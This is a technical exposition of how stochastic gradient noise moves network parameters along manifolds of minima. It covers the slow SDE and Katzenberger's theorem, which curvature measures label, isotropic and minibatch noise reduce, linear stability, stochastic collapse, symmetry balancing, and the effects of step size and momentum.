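The mixed term, with Σ⊥∥, acts when kicks to one side of Γ also tend to go forwards along it. On the circle, gradient flow returns along a radius. A kick of 0.1 outwards and 0.1 forwards comes back 0.091 radians ahead of the start. The opposite kick, 0.1 inwards and 0.1 backwards, comes back 0.111 radians behind it, because the same forward or backward step covers a larger angle closer to the centre. The two kicks are equally likely, so on average they cause a backward motion of 0.01 radians. Li and colleagues call this mixed regularisation, but the identity above shows that, for a given noise covariance, it too depends only on the shape of Γ. Minibatch noise, label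 noise and isotropic noise all have Σ⊥∥ = 0 at an exact fit.

This leaves the normal term, −½P∇³L[ℒ_H⁻¹(Σ⊥)], the only one that depends on how the curvature of the loss changes along Γ. Along a unit tangent direction v it equals −½ tr(X ∂ᵥH), with X held fixed, which is the drift of direct averaging in the new units of time. X can vary from point to point in any way the noise allows, so this velocity need not be the slope of any function. For example, Li and colleagues construct noise normal to a circular Γ that makes the parameters travel around the circle forever at constant speed.

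### Checking the equation on the two valleys

In the straight valley with noise of variance s² across it, H has the single normal entry λ. Then X = s²/(2λ), and the normal term gives a drift along x of

−½ · s²/(2λ) · λ′ = −s²λ′/(4λ).

Differentiating Φ itself gives the same drift. The second derivative of x − λ′y²/(4λ) with respect to y is −λ′/(2λ), and half of this times s² is −s²λ′/(4λ). This is the small-step drift from direct averaging, in the new units of time.

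For the hyperbola, we can apply Itô's rule to the imbalance Δ, which Φ preserves. The second derivatives of Δ are 2 and −2, so its drift is Σᵤᵤ − Σᵥᵥ. Label noise has Σᵤᵤ = δ²v² and Σᵥᵥ = δ²u², so the drift is −δ²Δ. This agrees with the decay rate of η²δ² per step that we found earlier without any expansion.

Isotropic noise gives Σᵤᵤ = Σᵥᵥ, so Δ has no drift. Distance along the hyperbola still drifts towards the flattest point, (1, 1). The two results are consistent because Δ changes faster per unit of distance further from this point. An outward step therefore changes Δ by more than an inward step of the same length, which exactly offsets the drift in distance. Comparing drifts from different calculations thus requires checking that they describe the same quantity.

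A related method works without small steps. Cowsik, Can and Glorioso (2022), in *Flatter, Faster*, study SGD with momentum and let the strength of the noise go to zero while the learning rate stays finite. A step of finite length does not follow gradient flow exactly, so they define Φ as the limit of the noise-free updates themselves. Without momentum, the straight valley shows what this changes. Each noise-free step multiplies y by 1 − ηλ, so the squares of the successive heights add up to y²/[ηλ(2 − ηλ)]. To second order in y, the new projection is

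x − λ′y²/[2λ(2 − ηλ)],

and kicks of variance η²s² then produce a drift of −η²s²λ′/[2λ(2 − ηλ)] per step. This is the finite-step formula from direct averaging, including the factor of 2 − ηλ. To simplify their general equation, Cowsik and colleagues afterwards let the learning rate go to zero as well, and arrive at four terms of the same form.

### Katzenberger's theorem

The mathematics long predates its use in machine learning. Katzenberger (1991), in *Solutions of a Stochastic Differential-Equation Forced onto a Manifold*, studied random processes subject to a force whose flow leads to a stable manifold of fixed points. As the force becomes infinitely strong, the process approaches a diffusion on the manifold that is determined by the first two derivatives of Φ. In probability theory, "drift" means any non-random part of such an equation, so the "large drift" in the paper's full title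 corresponds to −(1/η)∇L, not to the slow effective drift along Γ.

Katzenberger's theorem allows the noise to be any well-behaved sequence of semimartingales, the widest class of random processes with well-defined stochastic integrals. The class includes processes that jump, as SGD does, and the noise need not be Gaussian, which SGD's rarely is. Li and colleagues apply the theorem to the SGD updates themselves, with a force that accumulates by η at each step and a noise term made of many small independent jumps. As η goes to zero, the sum of these jumps approaches Brownian motion by the central limit theorem. The proof therefore does not depend on the stochastic differential equation for θ, though the equation helps to explain the method.

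*How seed banks evolve in plants* (Etheridge and Madeira, 2026) restates the result for processes with discrete steps. It requires that, at each point of the manifold, the derivative matrix of the force have one eigenvalue less than 1 away from −1 for each direction off the manifold. For a gradient step, the force is −η∇L and the relevant eigenvalues are −ηh, so the condition is 0 < ηh < 2. The upper limit is also where SGD stops having a steady variance across the valley.

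Two years after Katzenberger's paper, Funaki and Nagai proved a similar result by a different method. *Dimension reduction for stochastic dynamical systems forced onto a manifold* (Parsons and Rogers, 2015) compares the two. Funaki and Nagai allow the whole process to take place on a curved space, but require the noise to be Brownian motion. Katzenberger allows more general noise but takes Φ as given, and in applications Φ often cannot be found in closed form. Parsons and Rogers think this is why researchers often overlooked both papers and later rediscovered special cases of their results.

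In *Reduced dynamics of stochastically perturbed gradient flows* (2010), Fatkullin, Kovačič and Vanden-Eijnden studied a case close to SGD, in which a gradient flow with weak noise minimizes a function whose minima form continuous sets. They derived explicit equations for the diffusion along these sets. They also extended the method, without a rigorous proof, to infinite-dimensional systems, and used it to describe how noise moves a kink, the boundary between two phases of a material.

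### Three geometric sources of drift

Parsons and Rogers supplied explicit formulas for the derivatives of Φ for any strong force, including forces that are not the gradient of a loss. In that generality the flow can approach the manifold at a slant. The matrix ∂Φ is still a projection, but it projects along the direction of the fast flow, which may not be perpendicular to the manifold. When the manifold is a curve, their formula for the second derivative separates three geometric effects:

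- **The slant of the flow changes along the manifold.** A kick upwards may return close to where it started, while an equally likely kick downwards lands far to the right.
- **The manifold bends.** Even if all the flow lines are parallel, opposite kicks then meet the manifold at unequal distances from the start.
- **The flow lines bend.** Kicks to both sides can then return on the same side of the starting point, even if every flow line meets the manifold at the same angle.

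Flow lines bend even in the straight valley ½λ(x)y², where gradient flow always reaches the floor at right angles but follows approximately a parabola to get there. When noise acts only across the valley, this bending is the only source of drift, even if Γ is curved, because the other terms in the formula multiply the part of the noise that ∂Φ preserves, which is zero here. Label noise acts only across the valley, so it moves the parameters along Γ only because the flow lines of the loss bend.

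Parsons and Rogers illustrate drift caused by a bent manifold with the Michaelis–Menten model of enzyme reactions. An enzyme binds a substrate molecule to form a complex, which usually falls apart again and only occasionally releases a product. Binding and unbinding are fast, so the amount of complex quickly comes into balance with the amount of free substrate. The balanced states form a curve, and the slow production reaction moves the system along it. The fast flow lines are straight and parallel, because each binding removes one free substrate molecule and adds one complex. But the curve bends, so the noise slightly slows the average loss of free substrate.

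For 100 substrate molecules, 100 enzyme molecules, and equal rates of binding and unbinding in the scaled equations, the formula gives a correction of only about 0.14% to the main rate when half of the substrate is free. The rate at which product appears has no such correction. It depends on the total of free and bound substrate, which the fast reactions leave unchanged. This total is a linear function of the two amounts, so Itô's rule adds no extra term. On a solution manifold, the full gradient is zero, so nothing corresponds to the main reaction, and terms of this kind are the only source of systematic motion.

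In the plant model of Etheridge and Madeira, a mutation lets seeds lie dormant for up to a fixed number of generations. The fast dynamics make the proportions of mutants in recent generations equal, and the second derivative of Φ adds a drift that favours the mutants. In a population of constant size, this drift is not enough to give the mutation an advantage, because fewer mutants survive the early phase, before the slow equation applies. Etheridge and Madeira therefore had to calculate the slow equation's starting point separately.

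### What is proved, and over how many steps

The theorem of Li and colleagues requires the smoothness and rank conditions described earlier, and also that the slow SDE has a solution that never leaves the neighbourhood in which gradient flow leads to Γ. Under these conditions, for any fixed time T, the distribution of the parameters after T/η² steps converges to the distribution of Y(T) as η goes to zero. They also prove a stronger version in which the whole path converges, not only its endpoint.

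If training begins away from Γ, the parameters reach Γ so quickly on the slow clock that their path jumps there at time zero. The proof removes this jump by subtracting the initial gradient-flow path from the parameters and adding that flow's endpoint, Φ(θ₀).

Katzenberger's theorem shows that any sequence of learning rates going to zero has a subsequence along which the paths converge, and that each such limit satisfies the slow equation, at least until it leaves a chosen bounded region. In this setting, the theorem alone does not give convergence of the full sequence. Li and colleagues add that the slow equation has only one solution, in distribution, from a given starting point, so all convergent subsequences have the same limit and the full sequence converges to it.

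The condition that Y stays in the neighbourhood can fail. On the crossing lines uv = 0, for example, isotropic noise brings Y in finite time to the crossing, where the assumptions fail. The convergence then holds only until the path leaves a region where the assumptions are true. A jump to a different valley is less of a concern for small learning rates. Li and colleagues cite earlier work indicating that, under general conditions, such a jump should take a number of steps that grows exponentially in 1/η, far more than 1/η².

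Earlier proofs covered shorter periods or reached weaker conclusions:

| Work | Noise | Period | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blanc and colleagues | Label noise | η^(−1.6) steps | The trace of the Hessian falls by an amount of order η^0.4 |
| Damian and colleagues | Label noise | Many local phases joined together | SGD finds an approximate stationary point of the loss plus a regulariser |
| Li and colleagues | Any covariance that depends on position | T/η² steps, for any fixed T | The path converges to the slow SDE as η goes to zero |

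At η = 0.001, η^(−1.6) is about 63,000 steps, or 6% of one unit of slow time. At η = 0.0001, the local result covers only 2.5% of a unit. Showing that training reaches an approximate stationary point, where the regularised loss is nearly flat, does not establish which path it takes. Li and colleagues point out that the method of Damian and colleagues cannot deal with noise along the manifold.

The limit theorem gives no rate of convergence. For a given network and T, it guarantees that the slow SDE is accurate once η is small enough, but it provides no way to check whether a particular value, such as 0.001, is small enough. It also fixes T before η goes to zero, so it does not cover training that continues for much longer than 1/η² steps. Cowsik and colleagues note that the analysis by Damian and colleagues applies at a finite learning rate.

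## Which property of the solution does each kind of noise reduce?

Label noise reduces the trace of the Hessian, and isotropic noise reduces the product of its nonzero eigenvalues. Minibatch noise reduces neither once the model fits every example exactly, because the noise is then zero. All three results follow from the normal term of the slow SDE, which moves the parameters along a unit tangent direction v with velocity −½ tr(X ∂ᵥH). The noise affects this velocity only through X, which sets the weight of each curvature.

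### Noise that depends only on curvature

Suppose the noise is uncorrelated between the eigenvectors of H, and its variance in a normal direction of curvature h is s(h), with the same function s at every point of Γ. The Lyapunov equation then gives X the entry s(h)/(2h) in that direction. Along v, each eigenvalue changes at a rate equal to the corresponding diagonal entry of ∂ᵥH, even if the eigenvectors turn. The velocity along v is therefore

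−¼ Σᵢ [s(hᵢ)/hᵢ] ∂ᵥhᵢ,

where the sum runs over the normal directions. If S is a function whose derivative is s(h)/h, this is minus the slope of ¼ Σᵢ S(hᵢ). So the drift is gradient descent on Γ, and we can find what it reduces by integrating s(h)/h.

| Noise | Variance s(h) | Weight s(h)/h | What the drift reduces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label noise | δ²h | δ² | (δ²/4) tr H |
| Isotropic noise | σ² | σ²/h | (σ²/4) Σᵢ ln hᵢ |
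| Power law, γ > 0 | c h^γ | c h^(γ−1) | (c/4γ) tr(H^γ) |

Label noise weights all curvatures equally, while isotropic noise weights the smallest ones most, because the parameters fluctuate furthest in the directions where curvature is smallest.

### Label noise: descent on the trace

Under label noise the slow SDE has no random term and reduces to

dY/dτ = −(δ²/4) ∇_Γ tr H,

where ∇_Γ is the gradient along Γ. The trace falls at the rate (δ²/4)‖∇_Γ tr H‖² and never rises. Doubling δ makes the motion four times as fast but does not change its path. The motion stops where the trace has zero slope along Γ, which need not be where the trace is lowest.

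Li and colleagues prove this for any noise whose covariance on Γ is a constant multiple of H. They note that Damian and colleagues had extended the label-noise analysis to other losses with this property, such as the logistic loss. If some labels are noisier than others, the covariance is not proportional to H, and the drift no longer reduces the plain trace.

### Isotropic noise: descent on the product of the curvatures

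In addition to Brownian motion along Γ, isotropic noise produces the drift

−(σ²/4) ∇_Γ ln det₊H,

where det₊H, the pseudo-determinant, is the product of the nonzero eigenvalues. The corollary of Li and colleagues has ½ instead of ¼ because its proof uses H† for the inverse Lyapunov operator applied to isotropic noise, where the correct value is H†/2.

We can check the coefficient without the slow SDE. With isotropic noise, the equation for the full parameter vector is dθ = −(1/η)∇L dτ + σ dW, and its equilibrium density is proportional to exp(−2L/(ησ²)). Near a point of Γ, the loss is about ½Σᵢ hᵢzᵢ², where zᵢ is the displacement in normal direction i. Integrating the density over zᵢ gives a factor proportional to hᵢ^(−½), because a wider valley has more volume at low loss. The equilibrium density along Γ is therefore proportional to (det₊H)^(−½). Wojtowytsch (2021), in *Stochastic Gradient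 Descent with Noise of Machine Learning Type Part II*, proves this limit for a closed and bounded Γ if the loss grows fast enough far from Γ.

If the drift is −aσ²∇_Γ ln det₊H, the slow SDE has an equilibrium density proportional to (det₊H)^(−2a). This matches the correct density, which is proportional to (det₊H)^(−1/2), only if a = ¼. A coefficient of ½ would give (det₊H)^(−1), which is too concentrated in the wide parts of the valley.

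An equilibrium distribution may not exist if Γ is unbounded. On the hyperbola uv = 1, the only nonzero eigenvalue is u² + v², so the density per unit length is proportional to (u² + v²)^(−½). A short piece of the curve has length √(u² + v²) du/u, so its weight is proportional to du/u. Each interval from u to 2u therefore has the same weight, and the total is infinite. Isotropic noise makes the parameters wander along the hyperbola indefinitely, even though the drift always points toward (1, 1), whereas label noise moves them to (1, 1), where they stay.

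With several normal directions, the two drifts can also point in different directions. Take the loss ½(e^(2x)y₁² + e^(−x)y₂²), whose minima are the line y₁ = y₂ = 0. Isotropic noise reduces the product of the two curvatures, eˣ, so x decreases without end at the constant speed σ²/4. Label noise reduces the trace of the Hessian, e^(2x) + e^(−x) on this line, so x moves from either side toward the trace's minimum at x ≈ −0.23.

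### Noise for which the drift minimises nothing

For a general covariance, X is not a function of H, and there may be no S to integrate. The drift is then only a semi-gradient, equal to −½ times the slope of tr(XH) with X held fixed. The full slope would also contain the term tr(H ∂ᵥX). So at each point the parameters descend a function specific to that point, and there may be no single function whose slope gives the drift everywhere.

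If the variance is c·s(h), where c changes from place to place but is the same in all normal directions, the drift changes speed but still reduces Σᵢ S(hᵢ). It may not reduce this sum when the noise changes by different amounts in different directions.

Li and colleagues use this in their example of parameters that circle forever. Position on the circle is an angle φ. In the smallest version, there are three extra normal directions with curvatures 2 + cos(φ − φⱼ), where the angles φⱼ are 120 degrees apart. The noise variance in direction j is this curvature times 1 + sin(φ − φⱼ). The noise is therefore strong where the curvature falls in the anticlockwise direction and weak where it rises. Direction j contributes

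¼ [1 + sin(φ − φⱼ)] sin(φ − φⱼ)

to the speed of φ. Added over the three directions, the plain sines cancel and the squared sines have a constant positive sum, so the parameters move anticlockwise at constant speed. After a full turn every curvature has its starting value again, so no function of position can have fallen all the way round. Li and colleagues compare the arrangement to a three-phase induction motor. Damian and colleagues had earlier found such a case in experiments.

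### Minibatch noise after an exact fit

Minibatch noise vanishes at every exact fit, so every term of the slow SDE vanishes too. Y then stays where it is, and training can end at any point of Γ.

The valley ½λ(x)y² shows how this happens. Near an exact fit, the standard deviation of minibatch noise is proportional to the distance |y|. The fluctuations therefore have no steady size. For small η, y² shrinks on average by a factor of about 1 − 2ηλ per step, and its values over all later steps add up to y₀²/(2ηλ), where y₀ is the starting height. The total movement along the valley is then

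−(η/2)λ′ · y₀²/(2ηλ) = −λ′y₀²/(4λ),

which is the same as under noise-free gradient flow. With λ = 1 + x², x = 1 and y₀ = 0.1, x moves by 0.0025 and then stops, however long training continues.

If minibatch noise selects among exact fits, it must therefore do so either before the parameters settle on Γ or through an effect of finite step size that vanishes as η → 0.

### Linear stability

Finite steps can make some exact fits unreachable. Wu, Wang and Su (2022), in *The alignment property of SGD noise*, study training that starts with the parameters close to an exact fit. They replace the model with its linear approximation at that fit, and call the fit linearly stable if the expected loss never exceeds a fixed multiple of its starting value.

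Their result depends on how minibatch noise behaves near the fit. Let Σ₁ be the noise covariance for a single example, so that a minibatch of B examples has covariance Σ₁/B. If the errors and the output gradients are roughly independent across examples, Σ₁ ≈ 2LH, which means that the noise grows with the loss and is strongest in steep directions. The proof needs only a weaker condition,

tr(HΣ₁) ≥ 2μ₀ L ‖H‖_F²,

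for some positive constant μ₀. The Frobenius norm ‖H‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared eigenvalues, and is another measure of sharpness.

In one step, the noise adds η² tr(HΣ₁)/(2B) to the expected loss, and what remains of the old loss cannot be negative. The new expected loss is therefore at least μ₀η²‖H‖_F²/B times the old one. If this factor is above 1, the expected loss grows exponentially. A linearly stable fit must therefore satisfy

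‖H‖_F ≤ √(B/μ₀)/η.

Gradient descent without noise is stable as long as the largest eigenvalue is at most 2/η. Suppose η = 0.1, B = 1, μ₀ = 1, and H has 100 equal nonzero eigenvalues h. Gradient descent is then stable for h up to 20. The Frobenius norm of H is 10h, so SGD is stable only if h is at most 1.

The bound would be of little use if μ₀ shrank in larger models. Wu and colleagues prove that, with Gaussian inputs and unlimited data, the condition holds with μ₀ = 1 for any model that is linear in its inputs, however it is parameterised. In a small convolutional network, the measured ratio fell only from about 1.05 to 1.0 as the number of parameters grew more than a hundredfold.

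They also trained larger convolutional networks (VGG and ResNet) on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The Frobenius norm at the end of training was below the bound, and close to it in some VGG networks. The bound was tighter for smaller batches, as expected, since the proof counts only the instability due to noise. In another test, they ran gradient descent almost to convergence and then switched to SGD with the same learning rate. The loss rose exponentially, and SGD left the minimum in about ten steps.

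This happens only if the noise grows with the loss. If tr(HΣ) has a fixed upper limit and η is small enough for gradient descent to be stable, the expected loss can grow at most linearly with the number of steps. The direction of the noise also matters, because isotropic noise of the same total variance has most of its variance in flat directions, and the resulting bound gets weaker as the number of parameters grows.

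Linear stability rules out solutions whose sharpness exceeds a bound, but it does not favour one solution below the bound over another, so it causes no drift among them. The bound grows without limit as η goes to zero with B fixed, so it does not appear in the slow SDE.

The definition also uses the average over runs, which can grow while a typical run converges. Suppose each step multiplies the distance from the fit by 1.8 or 0.2 with equal probability. The average squared distance grows by 64% per step. But one step of each kind multiplies the distance by 0.36, so almost every run approaches the fit. The average grows because it is dominated by rare runs with many factors of 1.8. Exceeding the bound therefore does not prove that a typical run leaves the fit, though the escape experiments suggest that typical runs do leave in practice.

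### Attraction to places with little noise

Noise whose strength varies with the parameters can concentrate them where it is weakest. Consider a random walk on a line with no drift, whose steps have standard deviation s(x) at position x. The walker stays longer where its steps are smaller, and if an equilibrium exists, its density is proportional to 1/s(x)². HaoChen and colleagues found a bias of this kind in SGD. *Stochastic Collapse* (Chen, Kunin and colleagues, 2023) reports that they showed that parameter-dependent noise favours minima with smaller variance, while Gaussian noise of equal size in all directions does not.

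Chen and colleagues study an extreme case, in which part of the noise vanishes on a set that SGD cannot leave, which they call an invariant set. If a hidden neuron's incoming weights, outgoing weights and bias are all zero, and its activation function is zero at zero, the gradient of these parameters is zero on every minibatch, so they stay at zero. Similarly, two neurons in the same layer with identical parameters receive identical updates and stay identical. Each hidden neuron therefore has an invariant set, as does each pair of neurons in the same layer.

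Near an invariant set, both the average force away from it and the noise are roughly proportional to the distance x. A simple model is geometric Brownian motion,

dx = μx dt + ζx dW,

where μ is the average growth rate and ζ the strength of the noise. By Itô's rule, ln x has drift μ − ζ²/2. If μ < ζ²/2, x shrinks towards zero in a typical run, even if μ is positive and the average of x grows. This is the same gap between average and typical runs as in the example with factors of 1.8 and 0.2.

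Noise can therefore attract training to a place that descent on the full gradient would move away from, such as a saddle point or even a local maximum of the training loss. Chen and colleagues call this stochastic collapse and report finding vanishing and duplicate neurons in trained networks. It can occur while the loss is still well above zero, so it does not require label noise. It reduces the number of independent neurons rather than a curvature.

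Wojtowytsch considers noise that is equal in all directions but has a variance proportional to the loss, so it vanishes on Γ as minibatch noise does. Above a threshold noise level, the parameters have an equilibrium density proportional to a negative power of the loss. As the noise level falls to the threshold, all the probability collapses onto Γ. Its density at a point of Γ is proportional to the integral of

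(νᵀHν)^(−k/2)

over all unit normal vectors ν, where k is the number of normal directions.

At the threshold, this noise selects flat points by the same measure as constant isotropic noise. The integral is proportional to the volume of the ellipsoid zᵀHz ≤ 1 in the normal space, which is proportional to (det₊H)^(−½) for every k. With curvatures 1 and 4, for example, the average of 1/(cos²φ + 4 sin²φ) around the circle is ½, which is 1/√(1 × 4). Wojtowytsch describes this as a different measure of flatness from the one for constant isotropic noise, and for k = 2 gives a formula with the arithmetic–geometric mean of the two curvatures. That formula comes from an integrand with an extra square root, which does not match the theorem.

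This does not show that ordinary training has the same bias. Below the threshold, Wojtowytsch expects the noise to die out near whichever minimum the parameters approach first, so the starting point would matter. The threshold also applies to noise in all directions, whereas minibatch noise near an exact fit lies almost entirely in the normal space.

### How fast minibatch noise grows with curvature

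Training ends for many networks before they fit the data exactly, so some noise remains. With cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct class, an exact fit would need infinitely large weights. Which property the remaining noise reduces depends on how its variance changes with curvature.

The usual assumption that Σ is proportional to H needs a constant with the units of the loss, since Σ has units of loss squared per squared parameter and H has units of loss per squared parameter. For label noise the constant is δ², but for minibatch noise it must come from the data and the model. Zhang, Yang and Tu (2026) tested the relation in *On the Superlinear Relationship between SGD Noise Covariance and Loss Landscape Curvature*. They trained small networks with plain SGD on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, using three, six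 or ten classes. For one fully connected layer with about 2,500 weights, they computed Σ and H, and measured the noise variance along each of the 200 to 1,500 eigenvectors of H with the largest eigenvalues h. They then fitted a power law, variance ∝ h^γ.

| Data and network | γ with square loss | γ with cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 0.96–1.07 | 1.14–1.22 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 0.98–1.03 | 1.31–1.38 |
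| CIFAR-10, fully connected | 1.00–1.12 | 1.27–1.51 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 1.00–1.04 | 1.08–1.10 |

Each range covers the three class counts, and each value is an average over four runs. The noise was close to proportional to curvature for square loss, but grew faster than curvature for cross-entropy. The first column does not conflict with the vanishing of Σ on Γ, because the networks trained with square loss had reached more than 95% training accuracy but did not fit the data exactly. The constant of proportionality can shrink to zero while γ stays near 1.

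To explain the exponents, Zhang and colleagues pair similar examples of the same class from two minibatches. Swapping an example for its partner slightly changes the layer's input, which has the same effect as a small change in the layer's weights. The gradient therefore changes by approximately the Hessian of that example's loss times the equivalent weight change. If these weight changes are about equally large in all directions, Σ is proportional to the average of the squared single-example Hessians, while H is the average of the Hessians themselves.

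If the single-example Hessians have no negative eigenvalues, γ should be between 1 and 2. The variance is at least a constant times h², because an average of squares is at least the square of the average, and at most a constant times the largest single-example curvature times h. A few measured exponents are slightly below 1, so the approximations behind these limits are not exact.

The value of γ between the limits depends on whether the examples with the largest curvatures also point most strongly along H's steep directions. Zhang and colleagues tested this by replacing the leading curvatures of the strongly curved examples with their mean. This lowered the exponent towards 1 for cross-entropy but changed hardly anything for square loss.

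### What a power law would imply for the drift

If Σ equalled cH^γ on Γ with constant c, the drift would reduce (c/4γ) tr(H^γ), as in the last row of the first table. For γ = 1.5, a change in a curvature of 100 would count ten times as much as an equal change in a curvature of 1. Under label noise the two changes would count equally, and under isotropic noise the change in the larger curvature would count a hundredth as much. Cross-entropy noise would thus reduce a quantity that gives more weight to the steepest directions than the trace does. At the upper limit, γ = 2, the drift would reduce the squared Frobenius norm of H, which linear stability also limits.

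The measurements do not establish that real networks reduce tr(H^γ). They compare directions at one setting of the parameters, but the drift depends on how the noise changes as the parameters move along Γ. If c varies along Γ but is the same in every direction, the drift still reduces tr(H^γ), though its speed varies. But Zhang and colleagues found that γ differs between layers, and that several layers together need not follow a single power law. The covariance of the whole network is then not a simple function of H, and the drift may be only a semi-gradient.

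### Symmetries and balanced points

Noise can also select solutions through the symmetries of the loss, regardless of curvature. In the model f = uv, multiplying u by a positive factor r and dividing v by r leaves every prediction unchanged. Two neighbouring layers of a linear or ReLU network can be rescaled in the same way. *Parameter Symmetry and Noise Equilibrium of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Ziyin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studies continuous symmetries that, to first order, add a small multiple of Aθ to the parameters θ, where A is a symmetric matrix. For f = uv, A is diagonal with entries 1 and −1.

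The loss of each example does not change in the direction Aθ, so the gradient g of any minibatch satisfies g · Aθ = 0. One step of SGD therefore changes the quantity C = θᵀAθ to

C − 2η g · Aθ + η² gᵀAg = C + η² gᵀAg.

Gradient flow keeps C constant, because the η² term disappears for infinitely small steps. With finite steps, the noise changes C by an average of η² tr(AΣ) per step, and the full gradient adds a similar term. Noise raises C in directions where A has positive eigenvalues and lowers it where they are negative. For f = uv, C is the imbalance u² − v², and this is the exact formula that shows its decay under label noise.

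Rescaling also explains why the two effects tend to balance. Suppose u and v are the weights of two neighbouring layers. Multiplying u by r and dividing v by r divides the gradients for u by r and multiplies those for v by r, so the noise variances change by factors of 1/r² and r². The two variances are equal for exactly one positive r, the fourth root of their original ratio. Ziyin and colleagues prove that each family of equivalent points has a unique balanced point, as long as the noise terms do not vanish, and that the noise moves C towards its value there. The balanced point can be at infinity. For example, some kinds of normalisation make the output independent of the size of a layer's weights. A is then the identity, and C, the squared length of the weights, can only grow unless weight decay shrinks it.

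Ziyin and colleagues tested the prediction in two-layer linear networks with noisy targets. SGD reached solutions close to the predicted balance, while gradient descent from the same starting point ended more than an order of magnitude away from them. SGD raised the trace of the Hessian in some of these networks and lowered it in others. They conclude that SGD has no causal relationship with the sharpness of the solution.

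Equal label noise on all outputs lowers the trace of the Hessian, but unequal noise can raise it. For example, a linear network with an input of 1, one hidden weight w, and two output weights u₁ and u₂ can be trained on targets 2 and 0, with half the sum of squared errors as the loss. It fits the targets exactly when u₁ = 2/w and u₂ = 0. The loss then has two nonzero curvatures, w² + 4/w² for the first output and w² for the second. Equal noise on both labels reduces their sum, the trace, which is smallest at w² = √2, where it is about 5.66. Noise on the first label alone reduces only the first curvature, which is smallest at w² = 2. So if training starts at the point with the lowest trace, this noise raises the trace to 6.

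Symmetry-driven flow does not require an exact fit, so minibatch noise can produce it throughout training. How close it brings the parameters to balance depends on its speed. If time is measured in units of 1/η steps, the loss falls at a rate that does not depend on the noise, while the speed of balancing is proportional to η/B. If balancing is fast, the parameters stay near balance while they fit the data. If it is slow and the model can fit every example, the noise may vanish before the parameters are balanced. Ziyin and colleagues argue that this is not a concern for large language models, which do not reach an exact fit because the amount of training text far exceeds the size of the models.

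## How do step size, momentum and adaptive optimisers change the drift?

Larger steps make the drift faster and give more weight to the steepest directions. Momentum also speeds up the drift by raising the effective learning rate, but over a wide range of settings the drift still reduces the same quantity as under plain SGD. Adam, which gives each parameter its own step size, changes that quantity. Under label noise, SGD reduces the sum of the Hessian's diagonal entries, while Adam reduces the sum of their square roots.

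### Finite steps

The hyperbola uv = 1 with label noise shows the effect of step size most simply. In the notation of Hofmann, who writes a for the learning rate η and σ for the noise size δ, the imbalance Δ near the balanced point decays at the rate

a²σ²/(1 − a)

per step, and for small steps this approaches a²σ².

To derive the factor 1 − a, let r = uv − 1 be the true error and ξ the label noise, so the error on the noisy label is e = r − ξ. Near the balanced point, one step replaces r by about (1 − 2a)r + 2aξ, so the steady variance of r is aσ²/(1 − a). The noise in the next label is independent of r, so the variance of e is σ² + aσ²/(1 − a) = σ²/(1 − a). Each step multiplies Δ by 1 − a²e², so Δ shrinks by a fraction of about a²σ²/(1 − a) per step on average.

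The drift is 1% faster than the small-step formula predicts at a = 0.01, twice as fast at a = 0.5 and ten times as fast at a = 0.9. The corrected formula holds for any a below 1 if the noise is weak enough, with errors of order σ⁴. It fails close to a = 1, because it diverges there and the true rate does not. At smaller a, it matched Hofmann's simulations with σ between 0.01 and 0.08. Gaussian noise occasionally produces a step with a|e| above √2, which increases the imbalance, so Hofmann defines the rate using the long-run average of ln|1 − a²e²|.

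At other points on the hyperbola, where the curvature is h = u² + v², the same calculation gives a rate of η²δ² · 2/(2 − ηh). With η = 0.4, the drift is 1.7 times as fast as the small-step formula predicts at (1, 1) and 6.7 times as fast at (2, ½).

With several normal directions, this difference in speed changes what the drift reduces. Under label noise the steady variance in a direction of curvature h is ηδ²/(2 − ηh). Inserting it into the drift formula gives η²δ² times gradient descent on

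−(1/2η) Σᵢ ln(1 − ηhᵢ/2).

This is the regulariser of Damian and colleagues. Compared with the trace, it multiplies the weight of a curvature h by 1/(1 − ηh/2). A direction with curvature 1/η therefore gets twice the weight of a nearly flat one, and the weight grows without limit as h approaches 2/η.

### Fluctuations that have not settled

These formulas use the steady variance, which Schmid and Murray do not assume. In a single normal direction, with time measured as t = ηk, the main terms of their equation for the covariance C are

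dC/dt = −2hC + η⟨h_B²⟩C + ηs².

Here s² is the noise variance and ⟨h_B²⟩ is the squared curvature averaged over minibatches. The first term is the pull towards Γ, and the last is the new noise added at each step. A standard stochastic differential equation for SGD includes these two terms but omits the middle one, which comes from the finite step size.

If every minibatch has the same curvature, the equation gives the same steady variance as before and the same stability threshold, h = 2/η. Without the middle term, the fluctuations would settle at any step size. When the curvature differs between minibatches, ⟨h_B²⟩ is larger than h², which lowers the threshold. For example, if the curvature's standard deviation is half its mean, the fluctuations are stable only up to h = 1.6/η.

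Schmid and Murray tested the equations on 256 copies of a small network that told handwritten zeros from ones, all started from the same parameters. The equations predicted the mean parameters over 200 steps to within sampling error. Setting C to zero made the predictions worse, especially for small batches. This is direct evidence for the force that causes the drift, although the test began partway through fitting and did not follow motion along Γ. The predicted total variance was within 10% of the measured variance at low and moderate noise. With the smallest batches, a few copies moved very far from the rest, and the equations failed because they assume a nearly Gaussian distribution.

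### Momentum

SGD with momentum adds up past gradients with decreasing weights:

mₖ₊₁ = βmₖ + gₖ

θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − η₀mₖ₊₁.

Here gₖ is the noisy gradient, β is a number between 0 and 1, and η₀ is the nominal learning rate. Each gradient moves the parameters by η₀ times its size in the first step, η₀β times its size in the next, and so on. The total is η₀/(1 − β) times its size, and this factor is the effective learning rate η. With β = 0.9, η is ten times η₀.

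*The Marginal Value of Momentum for Small Learning Rate SGD* (Wang, Malladi and colleagues, 2023) explains why momentum's averaging of gradients does not weaken the drift. At the same effective rate, momentum multiplies the variance of a single step by (1 − β)/(1 + β), which is 1/19 for β = 0.9. But successive steps share much of their noise, so they tend to point the same way. In a random walk, the variance of the total displacement after many steps is therefore almost the same as for plain SGD, and the difference stays bounded however long the walk continues.

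The straight valley ½λ(x)y² gives the corresponding result for the drift. Solving for the steady variance of y with momentum, and using the effective rate η, gives a movement of x per step of

−η²s²λ′ / [2λ(2 − ηλ(1 − β)/(1 + β))].

This is the same as the formula for plain SGD, except that the finite-step correction is smaller. For small ηλ the two drifts are equal. Momentum also keeps the fluctuations stable up to ηλ = 2(1 + β)/(1 − β), which is 38 for β = 0.9, compared with 2 for plain SGD.

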